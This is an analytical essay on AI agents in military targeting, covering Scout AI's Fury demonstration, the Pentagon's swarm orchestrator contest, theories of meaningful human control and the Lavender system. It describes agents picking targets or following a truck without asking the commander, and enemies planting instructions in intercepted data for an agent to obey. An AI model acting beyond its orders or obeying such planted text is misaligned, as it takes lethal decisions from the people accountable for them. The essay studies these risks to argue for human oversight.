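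The ground vehicle reached its waypoint within minutes and released the drones, which flew towards the truck. Scout AI (2026) says that when one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the other machines and arranged the next steps. Fury then cleared a drone to attack, and the drone detonated its explosive charge on impact. The mission ended with a damage assessment, so Fury had completed the whole kill chain.

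The two accounts differ on what people did. TechSpot writes the system carried out the attack "without real-time human intervention". Scout AI says Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval and kept a human "in the loop for supervision". Both can be true if the commander approved the plan at the beginning and then watched. In that case, the approval came before any drone had found the truck, and the commander was at most on the loop for the strike.

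Scout AI says its demonstration used no script and no manual control. If its description is accurate, the demonstration shows that real machines can carry out the entire sequence from an English sentence to an explosion. The university trials showed less, since their robots were unarmed.

The demonstration does not show how often the sequence works, because Scout AI's announcement does not include the number of attempts. Even a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding in a single filmed attempt. The target was also easy to identify. It was a test vehicle, and the order included its colour and location, so Fury did not have to distinguish an enemy truck from a civilian one.

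An enemy would make the task even harder. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that Fury relies mainly on simple cameras, which have trouble in smoke and fog. Scout AI says the software can work with poor communications but does not mention jamming in its account of the demonstration. Steckler says that systems combining images with reasoning in language are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that reasoning models on drones decide far too slowly for battle.

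Some of the company's other claims would need separate tests. It says Fury can read the technical documentation of an unfamiliar robot and write commands for it. This would make it much easier to add machines from different manufacturers, but if Fury misread the documentation, its commands could make the robot do something unintended. The chief technology officer, Collin Otis, says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. The film could not show whether it does, because the only available target was the truck the commander had asked for.

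Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs this kind of work to remain competitive, but that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. The company has four contracts with the Pentagon and was competing for a fifth, on controlling swarms.

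### Interpretation of the order

The Pentagon's $100 million prize is for the same kind of software. DIU gave companies 12 days to apply, from 13 to 25 January 2026. The contest has increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints, and a company that fails one is out. Those that succeed can move straight into contracts to supply the software to combat units. This format weeds out software that does not work at all, but it also pressures companies to finish quickly.

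The Los Angeles Times reported in February that the competition would take six months, but ten months after its launch the Pentagon had not published any results.

The Pentagon has not named the entrants, but one entry became public when Bloomberg's reporters saw a document about it. In it, Applied Intuition supplies the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation integrates the parts, Noda AI provides the orchestration software that controls the drones, and OpenAI contributes an open-source model. Unnamed sources said the model would only translate commands and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets.

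A diagram in the document is harder to interpret. It places OpenAI's software in a section titled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines, and describes the software's role as command and control for "Mission Control". The section may contain several programs, of which OpenAI's handles only speech. Or the people who drew the diagram may have had a larger role in mind than the one OpenAI's spokesperson later called "cursory".

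Several people close to the contest told Bloomberg that it was critical to limit generative AI to translation and to keep humans firmly in the loop, according to DroneDJ (2026). This limit would help with clear orders, but not with ambiguous ones, such as "hit the truck by the church" when there are two trucks.

*Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (Richman, 2026) reports that Google was among the companies chosen to advance but withdrew after an internal audit.

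Accounts of the programme's purpose also differ in emphasis. The Los Angeles Times describes swarms that can make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention. Newsroom America quotes a Navy SEAL, Max Strasiser, who says the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Even so, an operator who directs ten robots has an average of only six minutes an hour for each, and software has to control the robot without the operator's attention for the other 54.

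### What slows adoption

The Pentagon's timetables are ambitious, and its record with drones suggests that many will slip. Steckler lists eight kinds of obstacle: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He expects them to hold back autonomous machines more than software alone. The evidence so far fits, since language models entered American targeting through an existing program at headquarters while Fury was still at the filmed demonstration stage. Agents will probably influence which targets people attack well before many agents control the weapons.

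Steckler's main example of a cultural obstacle comes from his own career. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The colonel who commanded the helicopter brigade recalled that the pairing raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which it treated mainly as a way for helicopter pilots to see more. Some units found the Shadow so unhelpful that they deployed to combat zones without it. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 gave Steckler's squadron an award partly for its commitment to the programme.

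The Army was slow to see drones as more than accessories to helicopters, and just as slow to give up a poor arrangement once it had adopted it. If an orchestrator misinterpreted orders, the same habits could keep it in service for years, particularly if officers who reported success did better than those who reported problems.

In 2023 the Biden administration's Replicator Initiative promised several thousand expendable autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that red tape was a major cause of the shortfall. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on using their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase,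 one for the aircraft and one for the munition.

The Pentagon has since abolished its slow formal process for defining what it needed, and has given single offices control over whole groups of related programmes. Steckler sees risks in this too, because companies may no longer know what standards they have to meet and officials in a hurry may skip checks. The department has also lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff, including people who knew how to do those checks.

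Data is another weak point. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, which makes it hard to use for training a model. The Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce. More data does not always help. When researchers trained self-driving cars on crash records, the cars learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

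A major war would remove many of these obstacles. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted first-person-view and fibre-optic drones because they looked low-tech, but changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory. Steckler argues, however, that by then it might be too late for the United States. It could not mass-produce drones without Chinese components that have no substitutes yet, and it would have to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its forces while fighting.

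He would modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, because careless delegation of lethal decisions could endanger soldiers and make them unwilling to use the systems. For the same reason, he wants people to keep meaningful authority over the use of force and to remain accountable for it.

The Pentagon's largest organisational step is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets the schedule. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

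Such a command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it in time, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Strasiser, who speaks for the orchestrator programme, signed the memo with one other person and helps run the project setting up the command. The command may well therefore become a main user of the orchestrator software. A single headquarters could prevent the kind of divided responsibility that hampered Replicator, but it would not give small drones better computers or supply the training data that the Army and Navy lack.

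## What meaningful human control requires

Steckler wants people to keep meaningful authority over the use of force. Diplomats and campaigners have pursued the same aim since 2013, calling it *meaningful human control*. It requires people to know enough about each use of force, and to keep enough influence over it and responsibility for it. The idea has wide support, but nobody has settled how much is enough. States agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but their consensus goes no further, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

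### A British promise

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, doubted that the promise meant much. Its paper *Killer Robots*, published that April, compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire by itself. It considered this legal as long as the software properly assessed the rules of humanitarian law.

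The promise and the note were compatible only if "human control" could mean launching an aircraft and leaving the rest to its software. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements:

- *Information:* the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing this particular target.
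- *Action:* a person does something to start the attack.
- *Accountability:* the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The word "individual" matters as much as "meaningful". One attack may hit several objects, but Article 36 holds that humans lose control when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

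In June 2013 a UK minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could run automatically, but that a person always set their parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters is not enough, since someone does so for even the most autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

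### Three accounts of control

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on Fury, was one of the first to try to define the phrase more exactly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from weapons that armed forces already use, because they reasoned that states would never adopt a definition that outlawed accepted weapons and that such a definition would miss what is new about autonomy. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, had proposed that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it.

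Their own account requires three things. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must give them effective control over it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* also stresses design, because operators become involved late in a weapon's life and can influence only what its designers left open.

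Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Although a human fires the weapon, this isn't meaningful control, because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but does have meaningful control, because the pilot combines their output with knowledge of the missile and the situation.

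If every accepted weapon must meet their definition, the definition cannot show that people have already lost control in some accepted practice. The two worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2015) told diplomats that its description of control did not settle whether states should adopt the concept.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) instead starts from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process may not respond to reasons in someone on a potent drug, and it may not be the person's own if they have been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for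 meaningful human control.

The first condition is *tracking*. The system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate this with image-recognition software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had only learned to look for snow in the background. A weapon could likewise hit only lawful targets in tests while responding to some irrelevant feature the targets shared. The condition therefore concerns what the system would do in other circumstances, such as whether it would detect children at the target and then behave differently.

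The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that their software confuses ambulances with troop carriers but leave responsibility for such errors to the commander, who accepts it but overestimates the software. Nobody understands both things, so the system is not under meaningful human control.

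On this account, control does not require anyone to be close to the attack in space or time. It also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, still controls it and is guilty of the unlawful attack.

Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners about targeting, thinks the debate focuses too much on the person who fires. Her example, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), is an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal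 assessment.

This routine strike would hardly count as being under human control if control had to lie with the person who releases the weapon. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed over everyone who sets objectives, vets targets, estimates civilian harm and imposes restrictions. For her, the useful question is how the whole organisation keeps control of its critical decisions. In an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the people who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control also counts the rules and procedures that people create for managing war as part of that control.

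The philosophers and Ekelhof agree that people can exercise control long before a weapon fires. They disagree about cases where every stage works as planned but nobody understands the whole. An analyst may know the target, an engineer the software and a lawyer the rules. Ekelhof considers that division of labour normal, but the philosophers' tracing condition requires one person who knows enough about the system to foresee its effects and accepts responsibility for them. This seems the safer requirement, because an organisation can divide a decision so finely that no one feels responsible for it.

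### Judgement or control?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the Geneva treaty talks, negotiators have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain uses a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", and considers it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without such involvement, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

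Article 36 says words such as "appropriate" and "judgement" can express the same or a similar idea, and Ekelhof thinks most disputes over these terms concern details. The choice of word can still matter, because a person can finish *judging* before launch, whereas *control* suggests some influence over what happens afterwards.

Suppose a commander has to keep enemy armour out of a mountain pass for two days. Scouts confirm that all civilians have left. The commander activates a missile battery that will fire at any armoured vehicle entering the pass, and knows the weapon well. Jamming will prevent anyone from switching it off before it shuts itself down after 48 hours.

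The Pentagon's phrase would probably permit this use of the battery, since a well-informed person judged that force was appropriate. Reviewers might still object to the jammed link, because the directive also calls for clear procedures to deactivate a system. Article 36's phrase would forbid it, because a vehicle that arrives on the second afternoon may be carrying refugees or soldiers who want to surrender, so an attack on it needs a fresh decision. Under the negotiators' phrase, states would have to agree on whether the boundaries of the pass and the 48-hour limit count as control. They might accept the battery in an uninhabited pass but reject it beside a village. Such flexible wording makes agreement easier, but it leaves whoever applies the text to decide what counts as control.

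### Can people delegate a legal judgement?

The advocacy group Article 36 argues that the law of armed conflict, which already governs every attack, requires human control. In its view, distinction and proportionality require moral judgements that only human beings can make, so a person must make them for each attack.

Proportionality supports the first premise best. No formula gives the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers disagree about what to weigh and how to treat doubt. The best objection is that some attacks, such as shooting down a missile over the open sea, need very little judgement. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence thought some autonomous operation was already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. But somebody still has to judge beforehand that the surroundings are uncluttered and will stay that way.

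The claim that only humans can judge is easier to dispute, because machines may make fewer mistakes. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. If software mistook fewer civilians for fighters, a rule that kept soldiers in charge would lead to more deaths. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that supporters of military AI expect greater accuracy and fewer casualties. The Ministry of Defence predicted in 2011 that sufficiently capable AI would probably exist in less than 15 years. That period has ended, but Steckler says recognition software still has trouble telling whether a person is a combatant.

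Better software could change that, but it would not settle the question of proportionality. Evaluators can count a machine's errors only if they know the right answers, and many proportionality judgements have no agreed answer. Article 36 also argues that the law's force depends on people choosing to obey it when they could break it. This is less persuasive, because civilians in the target area gain more from an accurate attack than from the attacker's freedom to break the law.

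The conclusion that someone must judge *each* attack faces a different objection. Roorda, whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks a commander can do all the judging in advance by following NATO's targeting procedures and using an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not require a last-minute decision, but they doubt the procedures are enough. Before launch, the commander would need to know how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time. The commander may be unable to assess all this, even if the procedures require it.

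Another objection is that the requirement adds nothing. Humanitarian law already obliges attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, as the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school of thought that treats meaningful human control as a way to help people comply with existing rules, and another that treats it as a new rule of equal rank. Only the second school would ban a weapon that met every existing rule but left no person in control. This disagreement may have practical consequences, since the British doctrine note interprets existing law as permitting such a weapon.

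### Who answers for a mistake?

According to the accountability argument, someone should answer for an attack that unlawfully kills civilians, but if a weapon picked the target, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Human control is supposed to ensure that there is such a person. This argument does not depend on how well machines perform.

A fault nobody could have known about, such as a bomb fin that breaks and causes the bomb to hit a house, differs from one that nobody was in a position to notice because of how an organisation divided the work. This distinction helps defend the first premise against the objection that many accidents in war are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to identify someone able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to punish.

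The usual answer to the second premise is that commanders remain liable. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime has still committed it, and a commander who sends an untested weapon into a town can hardly blame the software. This answer works well for intentional and reckless attacks, but less well when a commander had good reason to trust a weapon that then failed unexpectedly. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, so convicting this commander would be unfair, but an acquittal would leave nobody responsible. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from the 2003 Iraq war, when the American Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

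A requirement of control could also produce scapegoats. An army could have a junior officer approve each strike on a screen and then blame the officer for any mistakes. But under all the accounts of control, a formal approval is not enough. If the officer lacked the time or information to refuse, responsibility belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

### Does a machine's attack offend dignity?

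Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if these never made a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise this objection as the view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control a person's life and death, and they name the Holy See among its supporters. One way to put the argument is that those who decide to kill a human being owe that person some recognition of what they are taking, and a machine cannot give it because its software detects only that certain data match a profile.

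One objection to the dignity argument is that conventional weapons also kill anonymously. A gunner 20 kilometres away never learns whom the shell hit, and Ekelhof's pilot sees only instruments. If an anonymous death offends dignity, much of modern warfare already offends it. Defenders of the argument can reply that when a shell is fired, a person has chosen to attack those people in that place and could have refused, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon consents to the death of anyone who matches the target profile.

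The difference described in the reply is real, but it is one of degree. Artillery crews also fire at whoever is in a trench, and people who lay mines do not know who will step on them, so supporters of the argument would also have to criticise some older practices. It is also unclear why recognition should matter more than survival if a machine would kill fewer people. The argument does not apply to attacks on a missile or an empty vehicle, so it supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a rule for every weapon.

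### A ship's gun against missiles

Warships carry automatic guns because several missiles may arrive at once, too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre write that at least 30 countries have such automatic defences for ships, vehicles or bases, and that for decades their legality raised few questions. The crew sets the rules for engagement, switches the system on, watches it and can switch it off.

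The gun passes their test easily, as they intended. It meets Article 36's requirements only if switching it on counts as starting a single attack on all the incoming missiles. That seems reasonable for a few minutes of defence, but if the gun were left on automatic for a week, the word "attack" would lose its meaning. Article 36 recognises that lawful use is supposed to depend on the crew understanding what the sensors respond to and controlling where and for how long they operate.

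Under the tracking condition, whether the gun is under meaningful human control also depends on its surroundings. On the open sea in wartime, a small object approaching fast is very probably a missile, so the gun responds to the right facts. Near an airport, similar signals could come from an aircraft, and the same gun could be outside human control. The Patriot case suggests that this danger is real. In Ekelhof's view, the people who decide where the ship sails and when its crew may use the automatic mode hold much of the control.

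### A munition sent to search an area

A loitering munition that hunts for its own targets resembles the aircraft in the British doctrine note. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes to judge whether a weapon meets the standard by time, geography and discernment. For a loitering munition, these would mean how long it searches, how large an area it searches and how well it tells targets apart.

Suppose the munition looks for air-defence radars. On one mission it has ten minutes to search two square kilometres that a scout drone has just filmed. On another it has six hours to search 400 square kilometres. Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of sufficient information would probably allow the short mission but not the long one, because the commander cannot know who will be near a radar in the fifth hour. Article 36 would share this concern, more strongly if the munition could attack several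 times.

A munition that homes in on radar signals would attack a radar even if a school bus had stopped beside it. The munition does not respond to the bus's presence, though it matters morally. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people can make up for this by arranging the circumstances, for example by choosing an area with no road. On a short mission, the commander can check the circumstances personally, but on a long one the commander has to guess.

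Ekelhof's pilot is no more aware of the target than this munition's operator is, but other people had examined that particular compound. If no one has examined the radar before the munition finds it, no one in the organisation has assessed this attack, so spreading control across the organisation does not make up for the operator's lack of awareness.

### Seconds for each name: Lavender

Officers who approve machine-made target lists present the opposite problem, because they take part in every decision but may contribute nothing. The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in the magazines +972 and Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such systems, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say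 AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas*. Lavender marks people, whereas the Gospel, which the same magazines had described in an earlier investigation, marks buildings, according to the copy of Abraham's article in the AI Incident Database.

The officers said the army trained Lavender on data about known militants, including photos, phone information and social media connections. The training data also included data about some civil defence workers. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that its list at one point contained up to 37,000 people. According to Ynetnews, the officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90 percent accurate.

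Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the report, in which one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker.

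Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that one officer told the Guardian he had "zero added-value as a human", and that another trusted the software more than grieving soldiers. "The machine did it coldly," the second said. "And that made it easier." The officer meant this as praise, but it describes what worries defenders of the dignity argument. The sources said that before the war, several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed off on it.

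The army denies much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The army said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each.

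The army and the officers contradict each other about whether software predicted who was a militant. Their accounts of human review could both be accurate, because the army described its rules and the officers described what people did under pressure to produce more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible and identifies the main issue as what happens after the machine's initial assessment. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason for more careful review.

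If the officers are right, the approvals met Article 36's requirement of action, because a person authorised each strike, but not its requirement of information, because officers did not have to check why the software had picked someone. The officer who had 20 seconds also resembles the person with the light bulb in Horowitz and Scharre's example. The approvals fall short under Ekelhof's approach too, because her pilot may rely on others only if they have vetted the target, and here the targets were barely vetted.

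The system would still have met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control if senior officers knew the error rate, understood that reviewers would catch few mistakes and accepted both for the sake of speed. It would have done what those officers wanted, and its effects would trace back to people who understood it. The officers would bear much more of the responsibility than the person at the screen. Whether their decision was lawful is a separate question.

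If analysts examined each person independently, as the army says, Lavender could pass all of these tests. Either way, a person's approval keeps it outside the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Enemark argues in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament, that control can fall to an unacceptable level even in a system that is not fully autonomous. To judge whether that happened with Lavender, investigators would need to know how long analysts spent on each name, which intelligence they opened and how often they rejected the software's proposals.

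## Whether control survives when an agent interprets the order

Lavender's reviewers knew that the software's task was to assess whether a particular person was a militant, whatever they failed to check. An agent given an order in ordinary language first has to interpret what the commander wants. Jovana Davidovic, who studies the ethics of military AI at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that people lose control at this point, even if someone approves every strike. She made the argument in an April 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

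### A blue truck east of the airfield

*An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* quotes the order in Scout AI's Fury demonstration as "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". The order leaves a good deal open, including where to measure the 500 metres from. If the airfield is two kilometres long from west to east, a point 500 metres east of its centre is still on the runway, and a point 500 metres east of its eastern fence is a kilometre further on. Most people would dismiss the first reading, because they wouldn't describe a truck on the runway as east of the airfield.

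Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army, explains why orders in ordinary language stay ambiguous. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out everything the computer needs. People leave much unsaid when they talk to each other because listeners fill the gaps from their surroundings, the earlier conversation and a shared background. For example, "the blue truck" implies that only one truck matters but doesn't identify it. Speakers also leave some intentions unstated, such as the wish to avoid casualties on their own side.

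Ambiguous orders have long caused problems between people in armies too. Freestone's examples include the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, a disaster that followed from a vague order. Armies now use fixed formats for orders, and soldiers read radio messages back to the sender. Freestone expects the ambiguity to persist however good language models become, because language itself is ambiguous. The wording of an order would stay ambiguous, but a better model could still detect more of the gaps and request clarification.

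Suppose the drones find two blue trucks, one 450 metres east of the fence and the other 560 metres. As with the two trucks by the church, software that picks one has chosen the target. An agent that picks the truck closer to the order's description attacks the first, and the commander may never hear about the second. The developers either wrote a rule that stops the attack when more than one truck matches, or left the language model to determine whether the agent checks with the commander first.

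Suppose the spot is empty, and a drone finds a blue truck three kilometres down the road. The agent can compare it with earlier images and decide that it is the same truck. But to decide whether to attack it, the agent would also have to know why the commander wanted it destroyed. If the truck was carrying missiles, it is still worth attacking. If it was only blocking the approach to the airfield, the attack is no longer needed. Only the commander can settle this, and an agent that follows the truck without asking has made that decision itself.

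In a third version, the truck is where it should be, but several civilians are standing beside it. The order doesn't mention them, so if the agent goes ahead, no human has judged whether the attack is proportionate or should wait. A rule in conventional code could halt the attack whenever the camera detects a person within, say, 100 metres. The commander would then decide, if the detector and the radio link work. If jamming has cut the link, the developers must already have decided whether the drone holds back or attacks.

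Freestone recommends *back-briefing* as a minimum safeguard, in which the agent restates the order in its own words before it acts. The commander might read that the agent will attack one blue truck, between 400 and 600 metres east of the fence, within 20 minutes. This would clarify where the 500 metres begin, and it might remind the commander to add that nobody else may be near the truck. However, back-briefing takes time and does not guarantee that the agent will do what it has restated. It also does not help if the civilians arrive ten minutes later.

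### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic is less concerned with single strikes than with *data fusion*, which combines reports from many sensors and people into one picture, and with *battle management*, which assigns forces on the basis of that picture. Her example is Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons. She finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, but expects armed forces to use such agents for this kind of work. Her argument has four steps:

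1. Proposals for governing military AI require human judgement over the use of force.
2. Human judgement counts only if it helps to explain and justify the outcome. People must therefore make, or properly check, the interpretations that lead to an attack on one target and not another.
3. Language-model agents take over these interpretations when they do data fusion or battle management.
4. People cannot recover the agents' choices in time to judge them.

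She concludes that armed forces cannot justify using such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Other uses of agents may still be compatible with human control.

The third step depends on four features of agents. One is *initiative*, meaning that the agent decides for itself whether to send another sensor, ask a person or carry on. If it remembers that tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may carry on with less certainty than usual and accept a greenish truck as the blue one.

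Agents also interpret conflicting reports. A drone may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number of trucks. Davidovic thinks older software would probably just display the reading with the highest confidence. An agent might take the discrepancy as a sign that, for example, part of the convoy is hidden.

Agents also set their own *sub-goals*. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might divide the task into surveillance, threat identification and interception, and change the priorities when a new aircraft appears on radar. Their *memory* changes how they interpret later events. An agent may raise the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. An officer who doesn't know about the earlier pattern cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or had information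 the officer lacked.

### How far the texts go

Davidovic's first step, the claim that governance texts require human judgement, is accurate but covers less than her argument needs. She cites the draft that states are negotiating in Geneva, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That draft is not in force, and it deals with autonomous weapons. An agent that only combines data into a picture for an officer is not a weapon under the ICRC's or the Pentagon's definition. She also cites a report by an international commission on military AI, which covers the whole life of a system, from design to use. The report fits data fusion better but is not binding. Her first step therefore describes what many states and experts say they want more than what the law already requires.

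Much of this policy debate also accepts judgement that people exercise before a system is deployed. Davidovic considers the objection that developers and testers have already exercised enough judgement. She replies that their judgement can become too distant from the result, because once an agent has split up a goal, reordered the parts and revised the plan based on its memory, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's explain that result.

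This reply works better for narrow orders than for open-ended ones. The commander's intention still explains most of what happens when the order is limited to one truck, one place and the next 20 minutes, but the agent's own plans explain much more when the order is to keep a sector free of enemy aircraft for a week. How much control survives seems to depend on how much the order leaves the agent to decide.

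### Commanders already rely on staff

The most obvious objection, which Davidovic does not address, is that commanders have never made all these interpretations themselves. Intelligence officers read thousands of reports and pass on a few, and other officers turn the commander's goal into tasks. If a commander loses control whenever someone else selects the evidence, then generals lacked control long before AI agents existed.

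A defender of the argument can answer that the staff are human. If an analyst discards a report and the attack goes wrong, a person's judgement still explains the failure, which is not true if an agent discards it. Analysts also share the commander's training, so they are more likely than an agent to guess correctly what an order leaves out. Freestone adds that people can trust each other partly because liars face guilt, disgrace and punishment, and an army cannot court-martial an agent.

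An enemy may also find an agent easier to manipulate than a human analyst. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in the data can act as an instruction. Freestone describes how attackers plant such text on websites where a model will find it. In data fusion, the enemy writes some of the data, so an intercepted message could contain an instruction meant for the agent. Human analysts also fall for false messages, but they don't normally mistake them for orders from their own commander.

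This is a good answer to the staff objection, but it changes the conclusion. The commander may know as little with a human staff as with an agent, but using the agent removes the human judgement elsewhere in the organisation that Ekelhof's account of distributed control relies on. Someone who cares mainly about preventing mistakes could still prefer an agent that overlooked fewer important reports than the staff did.

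Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises a related objection. It describes AI as the next step in a process that began with targeting experiments in the 1930s and 1940s, in which engineers have moved more and more sensing and judgement into weapons. Davidovic treats agents as different because older software requested human input at preset thresholds, while a language model determines when to request it. She adds that the model has to interpret even an explicit rule about when to request input.

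That last claim is too broad, because developers decide how much initiative the agent takes over. In the system by Mendoza and colleagues, conventional code checks each plan, and the model does not interpret the checks. A rule that halts an attack when there are two matching trucks can work in the same way, although image-recognition software must first determine whether the trucks match.

### Logs and proposals

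Agents can record what they did and why, which a human analyst rarely does in full. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, discusses a proposal for databases that keep an unalterable "chain of thought" for each action. It calls this record necessary but insufficient, because listing the data that most influenced an action does not show whether the action was ethically right.

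According to NextGen Defense, Fury writes post-mission reports for commanders to review. These may help commanders find the cause of a mistake, but they come too late to stop a strike, so such logs are more useful for investigation than for supervision. The reasons an agent gives are also text generated by the model, and they may leave out what actually determined the decision.

Even if an agent only makes proposals and a person takes every final decision, that person may have little control. Davidovic argues that a military officer who approves a strike based on evidence the agent selected contributes little to the outcome, and compares this to a criminal case. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person.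 Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the police officer's omission explains the mistake.

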